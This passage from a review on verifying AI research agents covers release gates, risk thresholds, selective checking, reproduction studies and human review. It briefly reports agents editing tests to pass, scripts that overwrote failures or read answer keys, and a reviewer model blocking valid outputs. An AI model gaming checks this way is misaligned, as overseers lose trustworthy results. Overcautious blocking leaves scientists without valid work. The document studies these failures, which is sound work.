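In one test run, the labels for 50 and 100 bases of padding were swapped for one combination in the working copy of the table. All seven steps ran and passed their mandatory checks. Report A listed 50 bases as the best setting, with an average accuracy score of 0.284, compared with 0.247 for 100 bases. With the correct labels, 100 bases scored higher, at 0.269 compared with 0.262. In report B, the two mislabelled entries, ranked 9th and 12th, were in each other's places. Comparing the two reports wouldn't have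 revealed the mistake, because both came from the same faulty table.

The simplest response to a failed check is to stop the whole workflow, but that discards sound work on other branches. Checking every step as thoroughly as possible takes a lot of resources, and the harness still needs a rule for handling failed checks.

### From task contract to release

Acharya and colleagues built a release gate that makes these decisions separately for each output. Before the run, people write a task contract that fixes the scientific question, the source files (identified by their hashes), the required outputs and the tolerance for each one. The contract also lists the mandatory and optional checks, the permitted corrections and the spending limits. Neither the harness nor a language model can loosen a tolerance later to make a result pass.

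During the run, the system blocks an output if a mandatory check fails, crashes or is missing, however low the output's estimated risk.

The harness then follows the arrows from the fault and blocks only what they lead to. If the averages fail a check, it blocks report A and lets work on report B continue. If the source table fails, the harness blocks everything. A program that only inspects a file doesn't count as part of the scientific chain, so the harness doesn't trace a fault in the file through that program.

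To recover, the harness can retry a step, repair it or switch to an alternative method that the contract allows. It can also discard a faulty version and recompute everything that depends on it. Each attempt creates a new version and leaves the old one in the record. The contract in the example allows three attempts per step, six repairs in total and 60 units of cost.

The harness can also run the contract's optional checks, which this section calls added checks. They use extra resources, so the harness must determine when they are worth running.

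Before releasing an output, the harness reviews every step that produced it. It confirms that the files still match their hashes, that no newer version has replaced an input, and that no known problem remains open. Outputs that pass go on a list called the release manifest, because a finished file isn't necessarily cleared for use.

### Corrections that arrive late

Evidence of a fault sometimes arrives after the work is done. In the padding example, a corrected table arrived when both reports were finished but not yet released. The harness discarded all seven outputs and rebuilt them from the new table, which took 10.25 units, the same as the first pass. If it had received notice of a fault but no corrected table, it would have withheld both reports.

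If a notice arrives after release, the harness records a retraction. In the tests described below, it sometimes retracted too much, because a notice applied to a step and not to a particular version of that step's output. For example, if the harness had already replaced a faulty table when the notice about it arrived, it would still retract the reports made from the good replacement. Attaching each notice to a version would avoid this.

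Recomputing only the affected steps requires knowing which steps those are. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) tested what happens without a graph by asking a GPT-5.2 agent to update a memo about remote medical appointments after a change to unrelated information about staff recruitment. The agent should have left the memo alone, but it rewrote it in all three runs and added recruitment material in two. When the agent was also told exactly what had changed, it added recruitment material in all three.

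A system with the dependency graph left the memo untouched every time, which follows almost directly from its design because the graph showed that the memo didn't depend on recruitment. The more useful finding is that an agent without the graph did no better when given information about the change.

An incomplete graph can be worse than no graph. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) had models build graphs from the records that an agent had read while planning purchases, schedules and resource use. The facts then changed four times, and after each change the system recomputed either the whole plan or only the parts that the graph marked as affected.

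| Method | Fully correct plans, gpt-6-luna | Fully correct plans, gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 99.4% | 100% |
| Use the graph built by the model | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Use a complete reference graph | 98.0% | 100% |

Partial recomputation worked well with a complete graph, so most of the errors came from missing links. For example, an agent might choose supplier A without reading about suppliers B and C. If A later becomes unavailable, the graph doesn't connect the decision to the alternatives. In a smaller test that removed about 30% of the links, no plan was fully correct. The graphs built by the models also reduced the total cost by only 3.0% for gpt-6-luna and 10.2% for gpt-6.1-sol.

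Acharya and colleagues' harness is less exposed to this problem because it records each step's inputs instead of asking a model to reconstruct them. It would still miss an input that a program read without declaring it. When a laboratory can't rule that out, recomputing everything is safer.

### The threshold for release

An output can pass every mandatory check and still be wrong, so the harness needs a rule for how much risk to accept. A small statistical model estimates p, the probability that the output is invalid. The rule then weighs two losses, λI for releasing an invalid output and λW for leaving the scientist without a valid one.

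Withholding an output costs λW. Releasing a valid output costs nothing. Releasing an invalid one costs λI + λW, because the scientist has a wrong result and still lacks the right one. The expected cost of release is therefore

(λI + λW) × p

Release is the cheaper choice if this is less than λW, which means

p < λW ÷ (λI + λW)

Acharya and colleagues set λW to 30, which is the run's budget of 60 units divided between two outputs. They set λI to 150, five times as much. The threshold is then

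30 ÷ (150 + 30) = 1/6, or about 16.7%

If p is 0.10, releasing the output has an expected loss of 180 × 0.10 = 18. That is less than 30, so the harness should release it. If p is 0.25, the expected loss is 180 × 0.25 = 45, so the harness should withhold it.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse an invalid release is than a missing result. If it were 20 times as bad, the threshold would drop to 1/21, or about 4.8%. Acharya and colleagues tried this ratio on 477 recorded decisions, and the model that used evidence from earlier steps withheld the result in 399 of them, compared with 59 at the ratio of five. The right ratio can't be determined statistically, so someone who knows how people will use the result has to choose it.

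### When an added check is worth its cost

The harness can also run an added check before it decides. In the development data, such a check cost 1.98 units, caught 84.2% of invalid outputs and never flagged a valid one. With these figures and a p of 0.25, the expected cost of checking first has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The check itself | – | 1.98 |
| Catching an invalid output and withholding it | 0.25 × 0.842 × 30 | 6.32 |
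| Missing an invalid output and releasing it | 0.25 × 0.158 × 180 | 7.11 |
| Total | – | 15.41 |

Checking first costs about half as much as withholding the output and a third as much as releasing it unchecked. If the output passes, the probability that it is invalid falls from 25% to about 5%, well below the threshold. Checking first is also better when p is 10%, at a cost of 7.35 compared with 18. With these numbers, releasing without a check is the best choice only if p is below about 1.6%.

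The absolute size of the penalties therefore matters too. An earlier version of the system used penalties of 2 for a missing result and 10 for an invalid one, which give the same threshold of 1/6. At those values, a check that carries a penalty of 1.98 is barely better than withholding the result. In the final tests, that version released none of the 120 requested outputs.

The risk estimates were also fairly weak. Given one valid and one invalid output, the better of the two models rated the invalid one as riskier only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates became much more accurate once they included the results of added checks.

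The threshold doesn't guarantee a particular error rate, but *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that aims to. The method releases an answer only if the estimated risk is below a threshold that earlier results have certified against a target error rate. It releases nothing until it has enough evidence to certify a threshold. It also needs feedback after every attempt on whether the answer was correct, even if it withheld the answer. Such feedback is practical for exercises that a program can mark, but seldom for new research.

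### A test with planted faults

Acharya and colleagues tested the gate on the padding workflow and on a standard epidemic model that calculates quantities such as the peak number of infections. Each workflow has one shared step and two branches, and each branch ends in an output. The tests covered six families of scenario.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing is wrong |
| Harmless change | The input has a different format or equivalent units |
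| Silent error | One output is wrong, but no mandatory check fails |
| Outdated input | A step uses a version that a newer one has replaced |
| Shared fault | An error in a shared step or input makes both outputs wrong |
| Late notice | Evidence of a fault arrives during the run or after release |

Each workflow had five cases per family, for a total of 60 cases and 120 requested outputs. Each policy handled the same 60 cases, so the comparisons are paired. A separate program later checked the outputs against its own reference answers, and the harness had no access to the results of these checks.

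| Policy | Valid outputs, of 120 | Invalid releases | Added checks | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | All built in | 13.00 |
| Contain each failure to its branch | 64 | 0 | All built in | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules with recovery | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk model, evidence from the current step | 51 | 0 | 235 | 15.80 |
| Risk model, evidence from earlier steps too | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.65 |
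| Check every candidate | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.17 |
| Check at random | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.76 |

Containment alone saved 16 valid outputs that a full stop would have lost. The fixed rules could also repair faults, which further increased the number of valid outputs, but they let through 37 invalid ones, including all 20 with a shared fault. The rules handled all the outdated inputs correctly because the provenance record showed that a newer version existed.

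However, the fixed rules are a weak comparison because they never ran any added checks. They called for added checks only when a mandatory check found an error of at least half the allowed tolerance, and none found an error that large. When Acharya and colleagues checked every candidate under the same recovery rules, the invalid releases disappeared, even without a risk model.

### What the risk model saved

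The risk model that used evidence from earlier steps also released no invalid outputs. It required 31% fewer added checks than checking every candidate and cost 22% less, but it delivered 12 fewer valid outputs.

The values in the release rule make these differences comparable. Over 60 cases, the risk model saved about 331 units. At 30 units each, the 12 missing outputs are worth 360. Checking everything was therefore slightly better by the system's standard, although the difference is too small to mean much. The risk model would be more attractive if each check needed a lot of computation, such as hours on a computing cluster.

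Evidence from earlier steps helped in only one of the two workflows. In the epidemic workflow, the risk models with and without this evidence each delivered 49 valid outputs. In the padding workflow, the model with the evidence delivered 51 of 60, while the model without it delivered only 2 and withheld all 20 outputs from the clean and harmless cases. It probably withheld so many because some steps had no added check available and its estimated risk at those steps stayed above the threshold.

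The test also doesn't show that the risk model chose the right places to check. Random checking, with almost the same number of checks, released three invalid outputs, while the risk model released none. If both policies were equally safe, all three invalid releases would come from random checking about 13% of the time. This rough estimate ignores the pairing of cases, but the paired analysis by Acharya and colleagues didn't establish a difference either. The risk model cost about 2 units less per case for a similar number of valid outputs.

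All these results depend on faults that Acharya and colleagues designed. They also wrote the checks, so the checks were well suited to the faults. Every planted fault had a permitted correction that would fix it. The 60 cases came from only 16 independent groups, six of them based on a single published table. After seeing the main results, the team added the policies that checked every candidate or checked at random.

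Finding no invalid releases among 106 outputs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, even if the outputs were independent. Many of them shared data, so the uncertainty is larger. None of the policies could catch a fault that the available checks did not cover.

### Why the language model made no difference

Acharya and colleagues also used language models inside the harness, as proposers and reviewers. As a proposer, the model chose a correction from a short list once the harness required one. As a reviewer, it could approve an output or block its release, but it couldn't override a failed check or the risk threshold.

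The tests used Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, which anyone can download and run. These models have 24 to 70 billion parameters, and none is close to the strongest models available in 2026. Adding Llama or Mistral did not change the results. Gemma reduced the number of valid outputs from 100 to 84 when it worked with the risk model. All three left the number of invalid releases unchanged, at 37 with the fixed rules and none with the risk model.

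The reviewer approved all 846 outputs it saw, including 132 that were invalid. This isn't a fair test of its judgment, because the harness sent it only outputs with no failed mandatory check and no open problem, and the prompt instructed it to approve such outputs, though it could reject one if the evidence was contradictory.

With an earlier prompt, the reviewer answered "uncertain" whenever the optional checks hadn't run, so the version with fixed rules released nothing. Acharya and colleagues then changed the prompt so that a missing optional check was no longer a reason to object. The "uncertain" answers were partly justified, because running those checks reduced invalid releases from 37 to none. But the reviewer couldn't request a check, so its answers blocked valid and invalid outputs alike.

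The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that choosing from a short menu and approving outputs that had already passed their checks added nothing measurable. The code reviewer in auto_research, which could read the code and reject it, caught nearly all the planted defects that had passed the tool gate. Two commercial models added to the experiment later, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, made the same decisions as Llama and Mistral, but in the same restricted roles. A better test would let a strong model examine the data, request particular checks and write new ones, while the harness controlled which results were released.

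### Selective checking in other agent systems

The idea of containing agents' mistakes inside a workflow predates this experiment. *ControlA* (Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposed a conceptual framework that combines monitoring of the whole workflow with safeguards on each agent. It aims to detect errors early, stop them from spreading and recover from them, with provenance records connecting the parts. Acharya and colleagues tested specific release policies with similar aims.

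*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the placement of checks matters. The researchers deliberately introduced faults into individual steps in more than 100 workflows and measured the effect on the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most harm, because a misread instruction can affect everything that follows. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable.

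Sherlock places its checks in that order until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this produced more accurate answers than random or evenly spaced checks. Across three benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and programming, the whole system improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% over no checking. It also spent 26.0% less on checking than a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error.

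Sherlock starts later steps while it is still checking an earlier output, which reduced the time to a fully checked answer by up to 48.7%. If the check changes that output, the system can discard the later work and return to the last verified point. A rollback can't undo a physical action or a published figure, so those should wait for the check.

Sherlock uses language models to check an answer by critiquing it, debating it or comparing several versions. These checks sometimes made the answers worse. The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, so the gains may be smaller with a model that makes fewer mistakes. A laboratory could use Sherlock's method of deliberately damaging steps to find where its own workflow is fragile, then put deterministic checks there.

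*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) applies selective checking to programming agents. A small model scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the small model chooses among them. On 500 programming tasks with the MiniMax-M2.7 model, this raised the share of solved tasks from 75.47% to 77.20% while checking only 3.43% of steps. The total cost rose by 9%, not counting running the small model.

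Checking more often didn't help. When MiniMax-M2.7 compared alternatives at every step, it solved 75.27% of the tasks at more than three times the original cost. The improvement from selective checking is modest compared with the variation between runs, but a second agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also improved, from 72.60% to 74.27%.

SWE-VERIFIER chooses the agent's next action but has no rule for withholding the finished program. More than a fifth of the tasks remained unsolved, and a separate check before release would have to block the faulty programs produced for those tasks.

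## Checks by scientists, reproduction and experiment

A release gate can apply only the checks built into it. After release, scientists can look for evidence from outside the system, such as a second team's analysis or a laboratory measurement. The value of this evidence depends on whether it would have been different if the result were wrong.

### A ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight levels. A check ranks higher if passing it comes closer to guaranteeing that the claim is true, and if it is hard for an agent to pass with a false claim.

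| Rung | Check | What passing shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof | A formal statement follows from its axioms | Whether the statement means what the researcher intended |
| 2 | Executable test | A program gives the required output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the method suits the question |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | A sample or simulated system has a certain property | The reason for it, and anything the instrument can't detect |
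| 4 | Citation | A source contains the cited material | Whether the source is right and supports the conclusion |
| 5 | Stand-in score or trained checker | A number meant to track quality is high | Whether the number does track quality |
| 6 | Expert judgment | A specialist finds the claim convincing | Errors the specialist can't see |
| 7 | Agreement among agents | Several models give the same answer | Errors the models share |
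| 8 | The model's own opinion | The model rates the output highly | Almost everything |

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects any wrong step, however persuasively it is presented. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, points to a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication. Torres also describes mathematicians who are trying to extract a readable proof from a certificate that software has verified but nobody yet understands. Most empirical claims can't be checked this way, because no set of axioms implies that a particular compound binds to a particular enzyme.

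Executable tests can check claims about a program's output, but an agent can game them if it can change them. Zhou cites an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which the tests contradicted the task description, so a correct solution would fail. The strongest model still passed in 54.0% of these tasks, for example by editing the tests.

A measurement can show that a reaction worked, but an agent can still invent an explanation for the result, and the measurement won't reveal that the explanation was invented. When no measurement exists yet, as when an agent predicts the outcome of a clinical trial that nobody has run, a reviewer can check only the agent's sources and reasoning.

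The rungs are ordered by how hard it is for a wrong result to pass each check, not by how relevant the check is. A simulation shares a rung with a physical measurement, although it can return only what follows from its equations. Expert review ranks below an executable test, but an expert may be the only one to notice that the test checks the wrong thing. Claims in the same report can also be checked on different rungs. When an agent schedules a telescope and then interprets the spectrum, the follow-up observation tests the scheduling decision, but often nothing tests the interpretation.

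A check by language models remains weak even when more models are added. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The comparison treats the human reviews as the standard, so it doesn't count real problems that only the models noticed.

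### The Cygnus X-1 reproduction

Comparing results with published ones is a firmer check. For its first analysis, auto_research had to reproduce the measurements in *Polarized x-rays constrain the disk-jet geometry*, a 2022 paper led by Henric Krawczynski. The agents were instructed to use the published values as a benchmark without tuning the analysis toward them. The analysis took seven hours and cost US$55 in model calls.

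In the table below, z is the difference from the published value divided by the combined uncertainty, as in the earlier calculation for May. A negative z means the new value is lower.

| Quantity | New value | Published value | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, May | 3.37% | 4.01% | −2.29 |
| Degree, June | 3.73% | 3.84% | −0.25 |
| Degree, both months | 3.46% | 3.95% | −2.09 |
| Degree, May, second method | 3.36% | 3.9% | −2.21 |
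| Degree at 1 keV, from a line fit | 1.72% | 2.9% | −2.24 |
| Slope of that line, per keV | 0.53% | 0.58% | −0.24 |
| Degree, May, 2–3 keV | 2.58% | 3.5% | −2.36 |
| Degree, May, 3–4 keV | 2.87% | 3.5% | −1.63 |
| Degree, May, 4–6 keV | 3.76% | 4.7% | −2.31 |
| Degree, May, 6–8 keV | 4.99% | 5.8% | −0.80 |
| Angle, May | −20.5° | −20.7° | +0.11 |
| Angle, June | −24.9° | −25.7° | +0.24 |
| Angle, both months | −21.7° | −22.2° | +0.26 |
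| Angle, May, second method | −20.3° | −21° | +0.45 |

Every row is within the agents' limit of three standard deviations, but all ten values related to the degree of polarization, including the slope, are negative. The rows overlap, so this is weaker evidence than ten coin tosses that all came up tails, which would happen about once in a thousand tries. For example, the value for both months includes the May data, and the second method analyses the same X-rays again.

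The four energy bands give a fairer test, since each contains different X-rays and their random errors are nearly independent. To combine four independent deviations, add them and divide by the square root of four:

(−2.36 − 1.63 − 2.31 − 0.80) ÷ √4 = −3.55

Four results that each pass the threshold can fail it when combined. Combining measurements tends to cancel random errors, but not an error that shifts them all in the same direction.

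The formula for z also understates the disagreement here, because it is meant for values with independent random errors, such as those from two teams that observed the black hole at different times. Both analyses used the same observations, so most of the random error is common to both values and should cancel in the difference. A deviation of 2.3 is therefore a stronger sign of a problem than it would be if the observations were separate.

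A companion study by Domine, Liu, Krawczynski and colleagues found that the cause was event weighting, which gives more influence to the X-rays that the detector measured well. Weighting is a legitimate choice, and *The first X-ray polarimetric observation of the black hole binary LMC X-1* (2023) also used it in one of its two analyses. Here, the weighting meant that the comparison mixed a possible error in the code with a difference in method.

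Repeating the same request did not separate the two explanations, because all six later runs reproduced the offset, including runs with other models and newly written tools. To separate them, someone has to change one choice at a time, for instance by running the same code with and without weights.

The importance of the offset depends on the claim. The angles agree to within half a standard deviation and the slope to within a quarter, so the reproduction supports the original conclusions about the geometry of the gas around the black hole. It gives less support to the exact degree of polarization.

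A second team can also catch a mistake in interpretation. In another analysis, auto_research found a correlation of 0.947, where 1 is perfect, between the degree of polarization and the share of high-energy X-rays. Two of the 24 observations came from a source behind a lot of gas, which absorbs low-energy X-rays and makes the source's light look more energetic than it is. The pipeline didn't detect this problem. The companion study analysed the same data, and its reviewing agent flagged that the combined correlation might come from mixing different sources. The correlation did hold within two of the sources, which is better evidence for it than the combined result.

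### A-Lab and the identification of new materials

Unlike a reanalysis, a new experiment produces data the agent has never seen, but the laboratory still has to identify what it has made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, published in 2023, describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders to make compounds that earlier calculations predicted to be stable. Language models trained on the literature proposed the recipes, and machine learning helped interpret the results.

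A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares this pattern with the one expected for the target. The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, disputed the identifications. Suppose a predicted compound contains two metals, each with its own positions in the crystal. In a disordered version, the metals share those positions at random. The two versions can have nearly the same main diffraction peaks and sometimes differ only in a few weak ones. If chemists already know the disordered version, the laboratory may have made a known material and reported it as new. Leeman and colleagues concluded that this probably explained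 two-thirds of the claimed successes.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*, January 2026) acknowledged the concerns about identification by diffraction and wrote that readers could misinterpret their original claims of novelty. The corrected abstract reports 36 compounds from 57 targets, which lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%, and doesn't describe the compounds as new. The corrected count isn't directly comparable with the two-thirds in the critique, because making a target is different from discovering a material.

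Nobody disputes that the robots made powders and measured them. The problem was in inferring a structure from the X-ray diffraction pattern, and repeating the measurement would have produced the same ambiguous pattern. A better check would use a method that can distinguish the possible structures, such as neutron diffraction when the two metals scatter X-rays similarly, and would also search records of known disordered compounds. Ding and colleagues point out more generally that an autonomous laboratory can't take account of a feature that its instruments can't detect.

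Corrections also take time to reach other papers. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, still gives the original count of 41 from 58. An agent searching the literature could easily find the uncorrected number and cite it accurately.

### Agent reviewers that run the code

In computational research, a reviewer can often repeat the experiment. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and colleagues, tested this on a large scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on fairly small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

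The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. That is too many links for people to check by hand. Other agents used the saved files to recompute headline findings and reproduced every claim they tested.

A ledger can't show that the output file is sound. In one submission to a journal that the agents had founded, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer, and the paper's numbers could still have matched the resulting file. An agent editor found the fault by reading the code while the usual referees were offline. It read three submissions in 15 minutes and found a serious problem in each. In one of the others, a checking program looked up the answer key, and in the other, a prompt contained the functions that the model was meant to discover.

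After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The journal's usual referees read only the text, and their 1,408 reviews cost US$52.65, or less than four cents each. In a test on 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the limitation. Their objections therefore give an editor almost no help in choosing between flawed and corrected papers.

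A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data, which made the comments far more informative.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the criticisms labeled major did not overturn the conclusion, while a fifth of those labeled minor did. An editor who followed the labels would have made many wrong decisions. The test relies on each script being a fair translation of the criticism, and Maier doesn't give an error rate for that step.

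Code was less useful for deciding what a result meant. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. This inference is invalid even when the numbers are correct, because a small experiment can miss a real effect.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the study found the agents' research more rigorous than humans'. That comparison is weaker evidence than the code checks. Two Gemini models rated the text of 202 agent papers and 202 human papers, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. In a separate test, all 21 configurations of text-only judges failed a basic check that used papers with scrambled words.

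### What outsiders can rerun

Outsiders can rerun an analysis only if its authors release enough material. Ding and colleagues audited 24 working systems and recorded what a reviewer could obtain from each.

| Disclosure | Systems, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Where people intervened | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
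| Any method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

These figures differ in reliability. A second person independently classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first person 90% of the time on released materials, but only 60% on novelty checks and on how authors selected results, and 50% on the systems' level of autonomy. Some disagreement was inevitable because the second person read only abstracts while the first read full papers. Code is clearly much more common than seeds or traces, but the 38% for novelty is only a rough figure.

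Ding and colleagues also didn't test whether the released code runs or covers everything in the paper. Another audit suggests that released code is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an agent to compare 100 machine-learning papers with their code. Code was available for 87, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced for only 8. The papers were mostly ordinary research papers, so agents didn't introduce the problem of incomplete code.

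Ding and colleagues want the trace of an agent's run to be complete enough for a reviewer to reconstruct the run, so a screenshot or a selected conversation would not qualify. They also propose that researchers register their hypotheses before a run, because released code doesn't show how many hypotheses an agent tried first.

### What scientists want to check

Scientists need more than files, and some of their needs concern how the agent behaves. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) and identified five dimensions of trust. The last column of the table below lists records that a harness could keep to help with each.

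| Dimension | What a scientist wants to know | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Is the answer correct, and can someone reproduce it? | Data, code and test results |
| Privacy | Did the agent open confidential files? | A log of file access and outside requests |
| Objectivity | Did it ignore evidence against the favoured hypothesis? | All searches, including the sources it left out |
| Accountability | Who verified the result and stands behind it? | The name of the reviewer and what that person checked |
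| Transparency | How did it reach the answer? | The plan, methods and settings |

Several scientists already compared AI-generated answers with the original publications. They worried about tools that retrieve only studies that support a hypothesis. Checking the citations wouldn't expose the omission, since each could be accurate. The reviewer would have to search for contrary studies.

The seventeen people interviewed came from an existing network and can't represent scientists in general. The interviews show what they want but didn't test whether it helps them find errors. *From Overload to Insights* (2026) adds a little evidence from people who used an agent for scientific data. They were willing to rely on it when it cited its sources, explained its steps and let them intervene. Linked references let them compare a recommendation with the cited text, and a written plan made the generated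 code easier to review. These findings don't show whether they relied on the agent at the right times.

### A worked review of one result

A reviewer can follow the order in the microbial genomics guidance by Ang and colleagues, which leaves interpretation until last. In a hypothetical case, an agent reports that a hospital sample of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* is resistant to the antibiotic meropenem. As evidence, it cites a match to *bla*KPC-2, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down the drug.

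The reviewer checks the inputs first. The sample number and the hash of the DNA file should match the sequencing laboratory's records. The file should also contain DNA from only one species, because a contaminated sample could include a resistance gene from another bacterium.

The versions of the search program and the database of resistance genes come next. A newer release may have added, renamed or corrected the entry. Software changes can alter conclusions in other fields too. *Probing the accretion geometry of black hole X-ray binaries* (2025) reports no significant polarization for an observation in which an earlier paper had found about 1.3%, and bug fixes in the newer analysis software may explain the difference. A reviewer needs to know both versions to investigate such a difference.

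The parameters reveal a problem. The complete gene has 882 DNA letters, but the match covers only 530 of them:

530 ÷ 882 ≈ 60%

The program listed the match because the agent had set the minimum coverage to 50%. At a minimum of 90%, the program would have rejected it. A gene with 40% of its sequence missing probably doesn't make a working enzyme. But software assembles a genome from many short pieces, so the rest of the gene may lie on a separate piece. The reviewer should therefore look at where the match ends and search for the missing part before rejecting the claim.

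To check the execution, the reviewer runs the same search again on the same file to see whether the result is stable. The reviewer also runs it on two controls, one genome known to contain the gene and one known to lack it, to see whether the search finds the gene only in the first. The log should record any failed steps, and whether the agent first tried a stricter threshold and found nothing.

Even if the missing part of the gene turns up, the interpretation still goes too far, because a resistance gene doesn't prove resistance. To test for resistance, a laboratory has to grow the bacterium in increasing concentrations of meropenem. Until then, the report can state that the genome contains a complete *bla*KPC-2 gene and that resistance is likely, but not that the sample is resistant.

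### The cost of review

Agents can produce results much faster than people can review them this thoroughly, but automatic checkers can do some of the searching for errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many known errors such checkers find in policy research. On a test with one error in each case, the share rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. They measured false alarms separately, with an earlier model, so readers can't tell from the 99% how much time people would spend on false alarms from the newest one.

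That time depends heavily on how easy a warning is to verify. In the audit of machine-learning papers, each warning pointed to a particular place in the paper and the code, and about half came with a check that a person could run. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the warnings and judged 1.7% incorrect, and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial.

*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked a few of them. One flagged paper had stated that its simulations matched observations. Torrey considered the wording perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and found that the proposed correction relied too much on a single calibration that the field generally avoids. Durrett argues that experts spent their time on the AI's mistakes. Torrey checked too few cases to estimate how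 many of the 872 are wrong, but the episode shows why a warning about interpretation takes more work to assess than one with a runnable test.

Even useful warnings can be a problem when there are many of them. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the data and code from 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles (78%), and someone then has to decide which discrepancies affect a conclusion.

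Checking a sample is one way to limit the work. Suppose a report has 25 claims and five are wrong, which is close to the error rate that scientists measured for Kosmos. If a reviewer checks five claims at random, the chance of missing every error is

(20/25) × (19/24) × (18/23) × (17/22) × (16/21) ≈ 29%

With ten claims, it falls to about 6%. At 20 minutes per claim, checking five takes 1 hour 40 minutes, checking ten takes 3 hours 20 minutes, and checking all 25 takes more than 8 hours. Checking a sample is a good way to decide whether to trust a report as a whole, but it doesn't verify the remaining claims. Any claim that will guide a treatment or an expensive experiment needs its own review.

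### Approving without checking

When time is short, a reviewer may approve whatever looks reasonable. A record that contains only "approved" doesn't show whether the review was careful. Ding and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations don't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. In one study, an exercise meant to expose a model's weaknesses made people rely on it less overall, without making them better at spotting its errors.

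Reviewers also need access to the part of the work where the error is. In a study by Wang and Wang, people gave feedback to a coding agent but could see only its output. The agent never completed a full task, because many faults in the code can produce the same visible result. Progress resumed when the feedback could draw on the code. A scientist who sees only a finished graph has much the same difficulty finding errors in the work behind it.

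Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest in *The Hastings Center Report* that research teams appoint an "AI validator expert" or "AI guarantor" to oversee AI-assisted work and answer for its integrity. The appointment helps only if that person has the time, knowledge and authority to reject a result.

A laboratory can also test its reviewers, much as Zhou tested the code reviewer with planted defects. For example, it could mix 20 reports that each contain a known error with 20 sound ones. If a reviewer approves 18 of the sound reports but also 16 of the faulty ones, the reviewer has caught only four of the 20 errors, and approval is weak evidence that a report is right. The laboratory should then give the reviewer more time, better records or fewer reports before relying on the reviewer's approval.
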